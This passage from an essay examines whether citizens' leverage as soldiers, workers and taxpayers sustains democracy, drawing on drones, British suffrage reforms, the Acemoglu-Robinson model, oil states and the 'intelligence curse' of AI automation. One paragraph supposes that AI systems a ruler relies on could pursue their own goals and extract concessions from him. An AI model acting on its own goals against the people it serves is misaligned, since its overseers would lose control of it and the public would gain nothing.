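A defender of the theory can answer that rights outlast the need that produced them. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States stopped drafting men in 1973, and neither took the vote away from anybody. Athens also kept its democracy when it came to rely more on hired rowers. But Britain and the United States still needed workers, taxpayers and volunteers for their armies.

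This answer also doesn't explain why so many countries became democratic for the first time. The end of Soviet support for eastern Europe's governments, foreign pressure and rising incomes all probably contributed, and in some places, such as East Germany in 1989, soldiers would not fire on crowds. Hariri and Wingender's findings allow for such cases, because a halved chance of democratization is not zero. *Study* (2023), a press release about their research, likewise describes modern weapons as incomplete protection against democratic reform. The military theory is not a general explanation of democracy, and at most it supports the claim that mass war helped many men get the vote sooner.

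### Orwell's rule

In October 1945, two months after the destruction of Hiroshima, George Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb* that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, while "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombing planes inherently tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones. Almost any country could make muskets. Rifles were harder to produce but still cheap and easily smuggled, so Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could fight for their independence. Orwell added that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it".

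Orwell feared that the atomic bomb, which only a few states could afford, would divide the world among two or three super-states and leave the people they exploited with no power to revolt. He thought the result might be as stable as the slave empires of antiquity. The great powers did avoid fighting each other directly, but he was wrong about revolt. Most European colonies became independent within thirty years. An atomic bomb is no use to a government facing a crowd in its own capital, and guerrillas could still get rifles.

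The price of a weapon is by itself a poor guide to how much power common people have against the state. Scientia's *Democratisation Becomes Less Likely When Arms Technology Surpasses Economic Development* reports that a modern assault rifle costs the American government only 2.5 times as much as a flintlock did in the early nineteenth century, and it is far deadlier. The common people's weapon has therefore stayed fairly cheap, but the state has acquired ways to counter it. Libya under Muammar Gaddafi had 15.5 guns for every hundred people, a figure von Knebel quotes, but Gaddafi's opponents still needed NATO's aircraft to overthrow him. A reader replying to the online essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* points out that longbows, pikes and gunpowder had ended the dominance of mounted knights by about 1500, but democracy did not follow for centuries.

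### Drones in Ukraine and Myanmar

The first-person-view drone looks like a democratic weapon by Orwell's rule. It is a small aircraft, loaded with explosives, that its pilot steers through video goggles, and in Ukraine one cost roughly 400 to 500 dollars in 2024. The Ukrainian government put that year's output at about 2.2 million drones of all types, and it planned to buy some 4.5 million first-person-view drones in 2025. In early 2025 Roman Kostenko, a member of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, said that drones were causing about 70 percent of casualties on both sides. At about the same time, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. Both figures are wartime estimates and may already be out of date, because drone warfare changes so fast.

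Orwell's condition holds less well, because these drones can be countered. Watling and Reynolds found that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets, with jamming one of the reasons. Russia also made drones in enormous numbers. Two states buying a cheap weapon in bulk is different from citizens arming themselves against a government.

Drones had not replaced soldiers by then either. A pilot typically works with a navigator and someone who prepares the batteries and explosives, and often with another crew whose reconnaissance drone finds the targets. The team can launch many drones a day, but each needs their attention for as long as it flies. In April 2024, when drones were already everywhere at the front, Ukraine lowered the minimum age for mobilizing men from 27 to 25 because it was short of soldiers.

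The next step is for software to do more of the flying. In the systems Ukraine was fielding in 2024 and 2025, a person usually still chose the target, and software steered the drone over the last stretch even if jamming cut the connection. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reported in 2025 that such guidance could raise the success rate from between 10 and 20 percent to between 70 and 80 percent. If a pilot's success rate quadruples, that pilot can hit as many targets as four pilots did before. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade said it had attacked a Russian position near Kharkiv with ground robots and drones and no infantry, though people controlled the machines remotely.

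Myanmar is a better test of whether drones help people to resist their own rulers. After the army seized power in February 2021, resistance fighters converted commercial and agricultural drones into bombers. In October 2023 an alliance of ethnic armed groups used drones heavily in an offensive that captured towns and many army posts near the Chinese border. The rebels lost their advantage in drones when the army acquired large numbers of Chinese-made ones, along with jamming equipment, and by 2025 the army was retaking some of the lost ground.

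Even with jets and drones, the army still needed soldiers. In February 2024 it began to enforce a conscription law, and many young people fled the country to avoid it. The generals did not offer political rights in exchange for service.

### Arming the many, or doing without them

Some people read this evidence as good news for liberty. One reader of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argues that freedom grows when the best soldier is a skilled, fairly prosperous citizen, like the Greek hoplite, rather than an easily replaced peasant or one of a tiny elite. If the best soldier is now a young engineer with a drone, states will have to attract such people and keep them loyal. If it is an AI company's executive with a model that cost billions to build, the rest of the population may become little more than a source of legitimacy. The essay itself is more pessimistic. It predicts that robot soldiers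 may follow orders that human soldiers would refuse, and that governments may be able to find and kill dissenters quite cheaply.

The choice between these readings depends more on how many people it takes to use a drone than on its price. Cheap rifles helped the common people because every rifle needed someone to hold it, and the common people outnumbered their rulers. Orwell could take this for granted. If drones can find and attack targets by themselves, a ruler with factories can build the larger force, and a low price helps him at least as much as it helps his opponents. Even if a 500-dollar drone is a democratic weapon when it needs a pilot, it may not be one when it can operate without one.

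Even an autonomous force would need people to build, maintain and program it, though it might need thousands instead of millions. For a while, these people could have a great deal of leverage that most citizens would lack, perhaps enough to help a small group seize power.

A serious objection to this pessimistic view, raised by another reader, is that winning battles is not enough to govern a hostile population. Insurgents can sabotage mines, power lines and factories, and no practical number of robots could guard them all unless the ruler was willing to kill or drive out the inhabitants. Protesters can force a government into something like an occupation of its own country, so it still needs people to accept its authority. The American wars in Iraq and Afghanistan give this objection some support, since overwhelming technical superiority did not produce secure governments there.

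But the objection relies on the ruler having something to lose. Killing or expelling a population is monstrous, and it is also ruinous for a state that lives on its people's work. If machines also did the work, the ruler would lose much less, and he would be restrained mainly by his conscience, by what other states would tolerate, and by whether anyone he still needed would refuse to take part. Automating the army is therefore most dangerous when the economy is automated too. As long as a government needs its people's labour, they can still bargain with it, even if it no longer needs them as soldiers.

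## Britain's extension of the vote, 1832 to 1928, and the need for workers

Britain was the first country to industrialize, and its Parliament gave the vote to nearly all adults in five main steps between 1832 and 1928. For most of that time Britain had a fairly small volunteer army, and it did not conscript men until 1916. A need for conscripts may help to explain the reform of 1918, but not those of 1832, 1867 and 1884, which it cannot have caused. Britain is therefore a good case for studying the effect of workers' leverage separately from the need for conscripts.

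The table shows roughly what share of people aged 20 or over could vote before and after each reform. The figures are rounded from a series in the political scientist Robert Dahl's *On Democracy* (1998).

| Reform | Before | After | Main groups that gained the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1832 | 4% | 7% | Better-off householders in towns, larger tenant farmers |
| 1867 | 9% | 16% | Many working men in towns |
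| 1884 | 18% | 29% | Farm labourers, miners and other male householders in the counties |
| 1918 | 30% | 74% | Nearly all remaining men, most women over 30 |
| 1928 | 74% | 97% | Women in their twenties and the remaining older women |

### Riots and the reform of 1832

Before 1832, at most 3 percent of the English population could vote. Many boroughs that had sent members to Parliament since the Middle Ages had few inhabitants left, and in some a rich patron effectively chose the members. Manchester, the centre of the cotton industry, had no member of its own.

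Earl Grey, who became prime minister in November 1830, said that the principle of his reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". This is weaker evidence of his motives than it sounds, because he had to persuade landowners who disliked reform, and the danger of revolution was probably his best argument. The leaders of his Whig party had wanted to give respectable property owners the vote long before 1830, partly because they expected these people to support them.

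In August 1830 farm labourers began to riot near Sevenoaks in Kent, and the unrest, known as the Swing riots, spread across much of the English countryside. The labourers demanded higher wages, burned hayricks and smashed threshing machines, which were taking away their winter work.

In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) tested whether the riots changed how people voted. They mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within ten kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. General elections were held just before the riots peaked and just after, in the spring of 1831, when reform was the main issue. Constituencies with more riots nearby swung further towards the Whigs and Radicals, who supported reform. The riots explain about half of the reformers' gains on the lowest estimate and all of them on the others.

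Rioters might simply have lived in places that were already turning towards reform. To deal with this, Aidt and Franck used travel time from Sevenoaks. The riots spread along the main roads, so travel time predicts how many riots a constituency had nearby, and it probably had little to do with local opinion about Parliament. They also found that the riots did not predict the result of the 1830 election, although they should have if these places had always favoured reform.

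The 1831 election gave Grey a solid majority in the Commons, where his bill had earlier passed its first important vote by only 302 to 301. The House of Lords still rejected the bill that autumn. In May 1832 Grey resigned, protests broke out in the industrial towns, and reformers urged savers to withdraw their gold from the Bank of England. The king then agreed to appoint enough new lords to pass the bill if necessary, and the Lords gave way.

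Members of the Commons who backed reform in March 1831 had motives besides fear. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck (2019) found that peaceful campaigning and mass support for reform played an important part, and that some members backed the bill because their areas stood to gain seats. Violence in towns had some influence on members, but violence in the countryside did not. The Swing riots therefore seem to have frightened voters more than sitting politicians. In *How to get the snowball rolling and extend the franchise* (2013), Aidt and Franck found only limited support for the idea that economic modernization explains the vote.

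The rioters themselves gained nothing from the reform. The authorities hanged 19 of them and sent nearly 500 to Australia, and most farm labourers had to wait until 1884 for the vote. The episode fits poorly with a simple theory that citizens have leverage because their labour is needed, since the labourers caused the most alarm when machines were making them less necessary. They had leverage because they could burn a farmer's ricks, whether or not he still needed them to thresh his corn.

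### Needed, but easy to replace

Early factory owners needed many workers, but this gave those workers little power. The political scientist Carles Boix (2023), in *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism*, attributes this to the technology of the time, which split factory work into simple tasks that almost anyone could do. Andrew Ure, an enthusiast for the factory system, wrote in 1835 that improvements in machinery always aimed to do without human labour or to make it cheaper, for instance by employing women and children instead of men. Labour's share of British national income fell from around 60 percent in 1800 to 45 percent by 1845, and British men were shorter on average in 1850 than in 1760.

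Workers tried to use their numbers to win the vote. From 1838 the Chartists campaigned for every man to have the vote, and in 1842 they presented Parliament with a petition that they said had more than three million signatures. The Commons rejected it. When strikes spread through the industrial districts that summer, the government sent troops, some of them by train, and arrested many of the leaders. Working men got no concession on the vote for another 25 years.

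Boix thinks universal suffrage became possible when technology changed again. Early twentieth-century factories used electric motors and assembly lines, so employers needed workers who could read instructions and repair machines. Wages rose, incomes became more equal, and the rich had less reason to fear what poorer voters might demand. The timing does not quite fit Britain. In 1914 the richest tenth of people in England and Wales still received nearly half of all income, and much of the levelling came after 1918. Boix's account may better explain why British democracy lasted than why it began.

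Other factors explain particular reforms better. Competition between politicians clearly mattered in 1867, when a Conservative government without a majority passed a wider reform than the Liberals had proposed a year earlier. The government may also have been responding to large protests, including one in 1866 at which a crowd tore down the railings of Hyde Park.

Changing ideas about who deserved a vote probably had the most influence on women's suffrage. In 1918, politicians often said that women had earned the vote through their war work, but Parliament set the minimum voting age for women at 30, which excluded most of the women who had worked in munitions factories. When Parliament gave women the vote on the same terms as men in 1928, more than a million people were unemployed, so it was hardly responding to a shortage of workers.

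### Repress, pay or share power

It is not obvious why the rich, if they fear a revolt, would give away the vote when they could give away money. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2000), gives the best-known answer. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) later awarded them and Simon Johnson its economics prize for research on how institutions form and affect prosperity.

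In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a rich minority governs a poor majority. In most years the poor are too badly organized to revolt, but occasionally they get an opportunity. The rich can then either tax themselves and pay the poor, or let the poor vote. In a later version, published as a book in 2006, the rich can also use force, at a cost.

Suppose that 100 people have a total income of 1,000 a year. Ninety are poor and share 500, and the other ten share the rest. A successful revolt would destroy 40 percent of the total and give the poor the remaining 600. If the revolt failed, the poor would lose their income but suffer no further punishment. The poor would therefore gain, on average, by revolting if the chance of success multiplied by 600 is more than 500, which means a chance above about 83 percent.

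Now suppose a revolt would certainly succeed this year, but everyone expects the opportunity to be gone by next year. Over ten years, the poor would receive 6,000 if they revolted and 5,000 if they did not. The government can collect at most 200 a year from the rich, because at higher rates they would move their wealth out of its reach. A single payment of 200 is not enough to prevent the revolt. Paying 100 a year for ten years would be enough, but the rich will have no reason to continue after the first year, when the danger has passed. The poor expect the payments to stop, so they revolt. A government that promises to reward its soldiers after a war faces the same commitment problem.

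The vote solves the problem because it lets the poor set the tax themselves. If they take 200 a year from the rich, they will have 7,000 after ten years, which is more than they would get from a revolt. The rich keep 300 a year instead of losing everything. They would rather keep all 500, but they have no believable way to prevent a revolt without sharing power.

In the model, if the poor could threaten revolt every year, the rich would have to keep paying them, so the promise of money would be believable. A strong and permanent workers' movement may therefore win payments without winning power. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the nineteenth century, introduced a welfare state.

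They accept that new values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class all contributed to reform. But they think poorer people got the vote in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden mainly because of the threat of revolution. In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, Aidt, Leon and colleagues report evidence that credible threats of revolution also prompted reforms in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa, and that these reforms were intended to prevent revolution.

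The aftermath of the British reforms fits the model only loosely. Taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927, as expected if poorer voters wanted redistribution, though part of the increase paid for the First World War. In the figures Acemoglu and Robinson use, inequality rose until about 1871 and had fallen a long way by 1901, even though more than two-thirds of adults still had no vote then. The reform of 1832 fits even less well. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that in the basic model, giving the vote to only some of the poor achieves nothing unless it gives them a majority, and the 1832 reform came nowhere near that. It looks more like a deal with the middle class that made the workers easier to resist.

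The model's most important assumption for the future is that the rich cannot take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that coups happen, but argue that excluding people is difficult once they have the vote and have formed parties. How difficult it is depends partly on how much trouble the excluded could cause. The model deals with a threat that comes and goes, so we cannot use it to predict whether people would keep the vote if the threat disappeared for good.

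### Automation and Garfinkel's valley

Suppose that machines take over most of the work in the same small country. Total income is still 1,000, but the poor now receive only 100. A successful revolt would still bring them 600. With so little to lose, they would gain on average from revolting if the chance of success were more than about 17 percent. If automation also doubled total income and the rich kept all of the increase, the threshold would fall to about 8 percent.

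The same technology could also make a revolt much less likely to succeed. If the government could watch everyone and send machines against a crowd, the chance of success might be only 5 percent. A revolt would then be worth 30 on average, less than the 100 the poor already have, so the rich would not need to pay them or share power. Automation therefore makes revolt more tempting, but automated repression makes it less likely to succeed, and the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

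The example is simplified. People also revolt because they are angry or expect others to join them. The example also treats the division of income as fixed, but an elected government could tax the owners of the machines and pay the poor 400 a year, which would return their income to 500 and the threshold to 83 percent.

Garfinkel uses Acemoglu and Robinson's ideas to explain why democracy might flourish only for a time. In a farming society the rich live off land, which a government could easily divide among the people who work it, so they have a lot to fear from voters. A car factory is much harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one somewhere else. Industrial employers also benefit from some things voters want, such as schools. Industrialization also makes ignoring the public more dangerous, because crowds form more easily in cities and a stoppage in one place can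 disrupt a long chain of suppliers.

Full automation would reverse much of this. Most people might live on welfare payments while a few lived on their investments. Taking wealth from these investors would disrupt production less, and they could no longer claim to have earned it by working. Schools and hospitals for the public would not make anyone's business more profitable. Garfinkel calls the period between industrialization and full automation a valley, in which elites have good reason to fear the public but little to fear from its votes.

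Some countries extended the vote widely before they industrialized. India, for example, adopted universal suffrage in 1950, when most of its people worked on the land, and Garfinkel concedes that his account leaves many cases unexplained. Before industrialization, elites could keep the public out of power by doing nothing, whereas after automation someone would have to take power away from people who already had the vote, parties and courts. That ought to be harder, at least while those institutions still work.

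Goldstein and Salib doubt that revolt will become hopeless. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that new technology may make extremely destructive weapons cheap enough for ordinary people to obtain. Rulers might then have more to fear from the public than they do today, and a credible promise to share wealth would become more valuable. But a weapon that can kill many people may not be much use for taking over a government, and it gives the government a strong reason to watch everyone. Bostrom thought that a vulnerable world would need far more effective preventive policing.

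Goldstein and Salib also suggest that the AI systems a ruler relied on might have their own goals, in which case the ruler would have to bargain with them. This might restrain the ruler, but the concessions would go to the AI systems, and ordinary people would gain only if the systems chose to share them.

### When landowners stopped needing labourers

Machines have already replaced most farm workers in many countries, and democracy seems to have benefited. The political scientists David Samuels and Henry Thomson make this argument in *Lord, Peasant … and Tractor?* (2020). They begin with the sociologist Barrington Moore's view that landowners who depend on many cheap labourers will oppose democracy, because they want low wages, workers who cannot easily leave, and local police who take their side. Once landowners have tractors and harvesters, they no longer need any of this.

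Mechanization could happen very fast. California had 25 mechanical tomato harvesters in 1961. Six years later it had 1,000, which harvested about 80 percent of the crop's acreage. In the American South, machines picked 42 percent of the cotton in 1960 and nearly all of it by the end of the decade. White landowners there had fiercely resisted civil rights for black workers. Mechanization made their opposition less fierce, though it did not win their support.

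Samuels and Thomson compared changes in tractors per hectare with changes in democracy scores within each country, mostly between 1960 and 2000. A large increase in tractors (one standard deviation) went with a rise of about 16 points on a 100-point democracy scale. The link was about 40 percent weaker once they allowed for national income and democracy in the surrounding region. When they also allowed for worldwide changes each year, it remained significant for one measure of democracy but not for two others. Tractors and elections both spread in the late twentieth century, so some of the link may be coincidence, and Samuels and Thomson call their evidence preliminary.

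A ruler or employer who needs people may have a reason to bargain with them, but he also has a reason to stop them from leaving, which the theory of citizen leverage tends to leave out. Slave owners and feudal lords needed labour very badly and used force to keep it. If AI made forced labour pointless, some people would be freer.

Replacing everyone might not have the same effect. Many labourers who lost farm work moved to cities, where other employers needed them. Those who stayed were in a weaker position. In Malaysia, landowners who no longer needed many workers at harvest stopped providing a midday meal and the customary feast, and some forced tenants off the land. Landowners dropped their opposition to democracy partly because rural workers had become too weak to threaten them. Other groups, such as the urban middle class, still had to demand it. If machines also replaced people in the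 cities, it is hard to see who would have both the wish and the power to demand democracy.

### Why rich countries might cope

Boix's more general reason for optimism is that today's democracies are much richer than those of the nineteenth century. In a talk that GovAI published as *Carles Boix and Sir Tim Besley on Democratic Capitalism at the Crossroads*, he put American income per person at about 2,500 dollars in 1870 and 30,000 dollars now, both in 1990 prices. A given tax reduces a rich person's well-being less as he gets richer, so at some point he loses more by fighting democracy than by accepting it. A richer country can also spend more on the people who lose from a new technology.

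In Boix's data for 1900 to 2017, democracy is more common in richer countries and in more equal ones, and inequality harms democracy less as income rises. Like Goldstein and Salib, he expects elected governments to correct some of the damage through retraining, income support or even limits on the technology. He therefore thinks democracy is unlikely to break down in developed countries.

Boix sees two ways AI could still harm democracy. In the twentieth century, employers could accept public spending on health and education because it gave them the trained workers they needed. If AI lets companies employ only a small part of the population, they may see no benefit in that spending and resist paying for it. AI could also make its owners rich enough to block redistribution even if most voters wanted it. Boix notes that the richest 0.01 percent of American households gave between 10 and 15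 percent of campaign contributions until the early 1990s, and 40 percent in 2012.

Poorer countries may be at greater risk. If robots become cheaper than low-paid workers, companies may move their factories back to the countries where their customers live, and the countries that lose the factories may become poorer. Many of these countries are also not democracies, so voters cannot force a change of policy.

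Nearly all the rich democracies in Boix's data grew rich by employing most of their people. This weakens his case, because we cannot tell from these countries whether wealth protects democracy by itself or only when many people help to produce it. As he notes, the rich autocracies are mainly oil exporters, which need far fewer workers to produce their wealth. However, an existing democracy could begin to share the gains from AI while its workers still had leverage, which would be much easier than starting after they had lost it.

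### AI and workers' bargaining power so far

Early research found little sign that AI had weakened workers in general. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations where chatbots seemed likely to be useful, and compared surveys of their AI use with official records of their pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found no significant effect on either. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale University reported that the mix of occupations in the United States was not changing much faster than it had when earlier technologies, such as the internet, arrived.

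The position of young workers looked worse. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, economists at Stanford University, studied records from the largest American payroll company. They reported in August 2025 that since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations had not seen a similar decline, and the difference was larger in employment than in pay. Higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring by technology companies may explain part of this, though the decline remained when the economists compared workers within the same firms. AI systems have become much more capable since these studies collected their data, so the results are a poor guide to what later systems will do.

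Employment is also only an indirect measure of bargaining power. A better test is whether workers can still win concessions by refusing to work, and some clearly can. American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024. The contract they approved the following year raised wages by about 62 percent over six years and kept a ban on fully automated port equipment.

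Both groups were well organized, and their employers could not yet manage without them. Labour's share of income has been falling in many countries since the 1980s, so many other workers were in a weaker position even before chatbots existed. If the Stanford results are a guide, AI may further reduce workers' bargaining power without many dismissals, because companies can stop hiring beginners, and people who were never hired cannot go on strike.

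## Oil states and governments that do not need their citizens' taxes

People who lost their leverage as workers might still have some as taxpayers, because a government that relies on taxes needs its people to earn money and hand over part of it. Some governments already avoid this dependence by selling oil abroad. Several writers on AI regard these states as a preview of what could happen if governments got their income from machines.

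### How a rentier state works

Economists use "rent" to mean income from owning something, such as an oil field, rather than from working or taking risks. A rentier state gets most of its income from rent paid from abroad. Hazem Beblawi's *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (1987) sets out four conditions for a state to qualify: rent dominates the economy, the rent comes from outside the country, only a few people are engaged in producing it, and the government is its main recipient.

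Beblawi insisted that a rentier state's income come from abroad because someone has to produce the wealth that pays a rent. Domestic landlords can live on rent only if the country's farmers or manufacturers produce enough to pay them, but a state supported by foreign buyers needs hardly any productive economy of its own. He also considered how many people earn the income, so a country that lives off foreign tourists is not a rentier state in his sense if most of its people work to earn the money.

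The Arab oil states of the 1980s met all four conditions. Oil brought in more than 90 percent of government revenue, but producing and distributing it employed no more than 2 to 3 percent of the labour force. Beblawi thought that people who pay almost no taxes demand much less say in politics. In the early 1950s Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim of Kuwait began to buy land from notable families at prices that had little to do with market value, which gave them a stake in his state. Other citizens came to expect free or very cheap schools and hospitals, and a government job if they wanted one, though Beblawi wrote that civil servants usually saw their main duty as being in the office during working hours.

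The Gulf states need many workers, but most are foreigners who cannot vote and have no right to stay. When Beblawi was writing, a foreigner who wanted to practise a trade often needed a local sponsor, who lent his name in return for a share of the proceeds. Like the slaves and resident foreigners of Athens, these workers are necessary to the state but have little power over it. Citizens profit from the arrangement, so they have a reason to defend it.

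Oil money also pays for soldiers and police. A ruler who does not need his people's taxes may still fear a revolt. In early 2011, as protests brought down the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion in spending on housing, wages and benefits, along with 60,000 new jobs in the ministry that runs the police.

The few workers who produce a country's oil can have great leverage over its government. In late 1978 striking oil workers shut down most of Iran's production and helped overthrow the shah, who had spent much of his oil income on the army. But a small workforce is easier to replace than a large one. When employees of Venezuela's state oil company went on strike against President Hugo Chávez in December 2002, he dismissed about 18,000 of them and had much of the industry running again within months.

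### Does oil hinder democracy?

In 2001 the American political scientist Michael Ross published a test of the theory, and his findings started a long dispute. He gave each of 113 countries a democracy score from 0 to 10 for the years 1971 to 1997, and asked whether its exports of oil and other fuels, relative to the size of its economy, predicted its score five years later. He allowed for income, the country's earlier score, the Muslim share of its population and whether it belonged to the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. He estimated that being as dependent on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria was in 1995 would lower a country's score by 1.5 points. Exports of food and other farm products did not lower the score. This fits Beblawi's theory, because farming employs many people and yields little rent.

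Ross was less able to show how oil harms democracy. Countries that relied more on taxing their people and companies tended to become more democratic, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 percent. Accounting for government spending reduced it by 7 percent, and accounting for military spending reduced it by 6 percent. Low taxes, generous benefits and well-funded armies may all play a part, but these figures leave most of the effect unexplained.

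Oil states also differ from other countries in many ways besides oil, and monarchs ruled the Arabian Peninsula long before oil was produced there. When Ross controlled for everything else distinctive about the peninsula, the effect of oil fell by about 60 percent. He reported in a footnote that the effect was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself at other times.

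Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo centred their 2011 study on that kind of comparison. Using records going back to 1800, they tracked countries as their income from oil and minerals changed, and found no sign that this income made them less democratic. In *The big oil change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) split the same data by date. They concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that oil had been a marked obstacle to democracy since about 1980. Oil can make a ruler independent of his people only if his government receives the profits, and *The big oil change* attributes the shift to governments in developing countries taking over profits in the 1970s that foreign companies had previously kept.

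A pattern can appear by chance when researchers choose a dividing date in hindsight, and Ross was defending his own finding. But Ranjit Lall, who wrote neither study, reached the same conclusion in 2017 using a different method. Statistical studies often leave out country-years for which some figures are missing, whereas Lall's method estimates those figures. Researchers can also use geology to check the finding, because politics cannot affect where oil formed. One such study, *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development*, reports that oil production impedes democracy and increases corruption, but not that it leads to more coup attempts or political purges.

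If oil keeps autocrats in power, they should become weaker as it runs out. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries through at least ten years of falling production. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic than before. Much of the world was also becoming more democratic in those decades, so that figure overstates the effect of declining oil. Relative to the general trend, the countries' democracy scores rose by 9 percentage points on average over 15 years, and by about 20 among the larger producers.

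Political scientists still disagree about how oil affects democracy. Ross (2015) reviewed hundreds of studies and concluded that there is robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, wrote that the field was perhaps further from a consensus than it had been a decade or more earlier. *New evidence on the oil-democracy nexus*, which covers 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014, finds that the link between oil and democracy depends on what else the analysis takes into account. The best-supported claim is the narrower one that oil helps existing autocracies survive. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, see no agreement that oil harms democracy in general, but they accept that large amounts of it stabilize authoritarian rule.

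Latin America is the main exception to the link between oil and authoritarian rule. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, the political scientist Thad Dunning showed that the region's oil-rich countries have on average been more democratic than their neighbours. Oil money can pay for what poor voters want, so landowners and industrialists have less reason to fear elections. Von Knebel suggests that oil wealth keeps the Gulf states authoritarian because an oil field cannot move abroad to escape taxation. The two explanations are compatible, because oil may lower the cost of democracy for elites whose wealth comes from elsewhere, while elites who live off the oil itself stand to lose that income.

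### Kuwait and Norway

Kuwait's rulers once depended on its merchants, who paid customs duties and lent them money. In 1938 the merchants pressed the ruler into accepting an elected council, but he dissolved it within months. Prospectors struck oil the same year, and by the 1950s the ruling family no longer needed the merchants' money. Kuwait adopted a constitution in 1962, and for decades its parliament was the most outspoken in the Gulf. But voters could never remove the emir, who appoints the prime minister. In May 2024 the emir dissolved the parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

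Norway adopted its constitution in 1814, introduced universal male suffrage in 1898 and extended the vote to all women in 1913. When it began producing oil in 1971, it already had competing parties, strong trade unions and officials who were used to answering to parliament.

The two governments also depend on oil to different degrees. Oil supplies roughly nine-tenths of the Kuwaiti government's revenue. In Norway, oil and gas usually bring in well under half, and the government puts that money into an investment fund. Under a guideline adopted in 2001, it normally spends only the return it expects the fund to earn, which it has estimated at 3 percent a year since 2017. Ordinary taxes, which are high, pay for most public services. Parliament votes on the withdrawal each year, and the fund publishes its investments. Kuwait has an older fund of the same kind, but the law forbids the managers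 to disclose its accounts to the public.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) apply the oil states' experience to AI in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays. They expect companies to stop hiring beginners and then lay off workers level by level, which they call pyramid replacement. Power would pass to whoever owned the machines, and today's hierarchies might become permanent. In an earlier essay with the same title, Drago argued, much as Boix does, that spending on education would no longer pay off for governments and companies that got their income from AI, and that they might then neglect people as many resource-rich states do.

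Some oil states neglect their citizens more than others. The Gulf monarchies look after theirs rather well, partly because they have so much oil income per citizen that they can easily afford to. Beblawi also points to a long tribal tradition of buying loyalty. If AI made a country very rich, its rulers might be generous for similar reasons. The comparison therefore gives more reason to worry about people's freedom than about their standard of living.

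A reader commenting on *The Intelligence Curse* objects that the essays' contrast between Norway and the Congo can't prove that institutions made the difference, because the two countries differ in too many other ways. The statistical studies answer this only in part, since few of them follow rich democracies that found oil. The reader also doubts that AI could learn to do every job and still remain safely in the hands of a few owners with roughly equal systems. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) considers it improbable, but very damaging if it happened, that a highly concentrated AI economy would destroy democratic institutions, and thinks AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

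Drago and Laine's remedies aim to keep power dispersed. They want technology that protects people against the dangers of AI, so that governments have less reason to centralize control of it. They also want to spread AI that ordinary people can use for themselves, and to democratize institutions as AI grows more powerful. A Bankless podcast interview, *The Intelligence Curse*, covered open-source AI, which anyone with suitable hardware can run without the developer's permission. But as with the chess programs, tools that make people more productive would strengthen their position only until the tools could do the whole job.

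### Income from inside the country

Goldstein and Salib think such arguments misuse Beblawi, who wrote about income from abroad. A government that taxed AI companies at home would depend on the citizens who owned them, and it would lose revenue if those owners refused to pay or shut down production, just as it does in a strike. Goldstein and Salib are answering a paper on gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence as AI replaces people in many small steps, but their reply applies equally to Drago and Laine.

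Beblawi did explicitly write that even a large internal rent does not make a rentier economy. But he reasoned that someone at home must be productive enough to pay the rent, and in 1987 that meant a large number of people. If machines did nearly all the work, a country could have a productive economy with hardly anyone working in it. Where the income came from would then matter less than Beblawi's other condition, that only a few people produce the wealth. Malik (2017) already argues for a broader idea of rent in the Arab world that includes the rents governments create by manipulating their own economies.

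Goldstein and Salib add that redistribution would keep people powerful as customers. Suppose AI companies produce goods worth 1,000 a year, and the government taxes away 400 and gives it to citizens, who spend it on the companies' goods. The citizens' tastes will then affect what the companies make. But any income the government gets from citizens is money it first gave them. If it stopped paying them, it could keep the 400 and buy the goods itself. The citizens' spending therefore influences the economy but gives them little power over the state.

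### Who would own the AI

Goldstein and Salib's reply is stronger under some patterns of ownership than others. They mention four patterns, and criticize the paper they are answering for barely addressing which is likely.

If the government owned a single dominant AI system, it would resemble an oil monarchy more than a state funded by taxes. The income would go straight to the government, and no private owner could withhold it. The government would not need taxpayers' cooperation, so people would have to rely on elections and the law to constrain it. Goldstein and Salib point to Norway, which has a large, partly nationalized resource but remains responsive to its voters.

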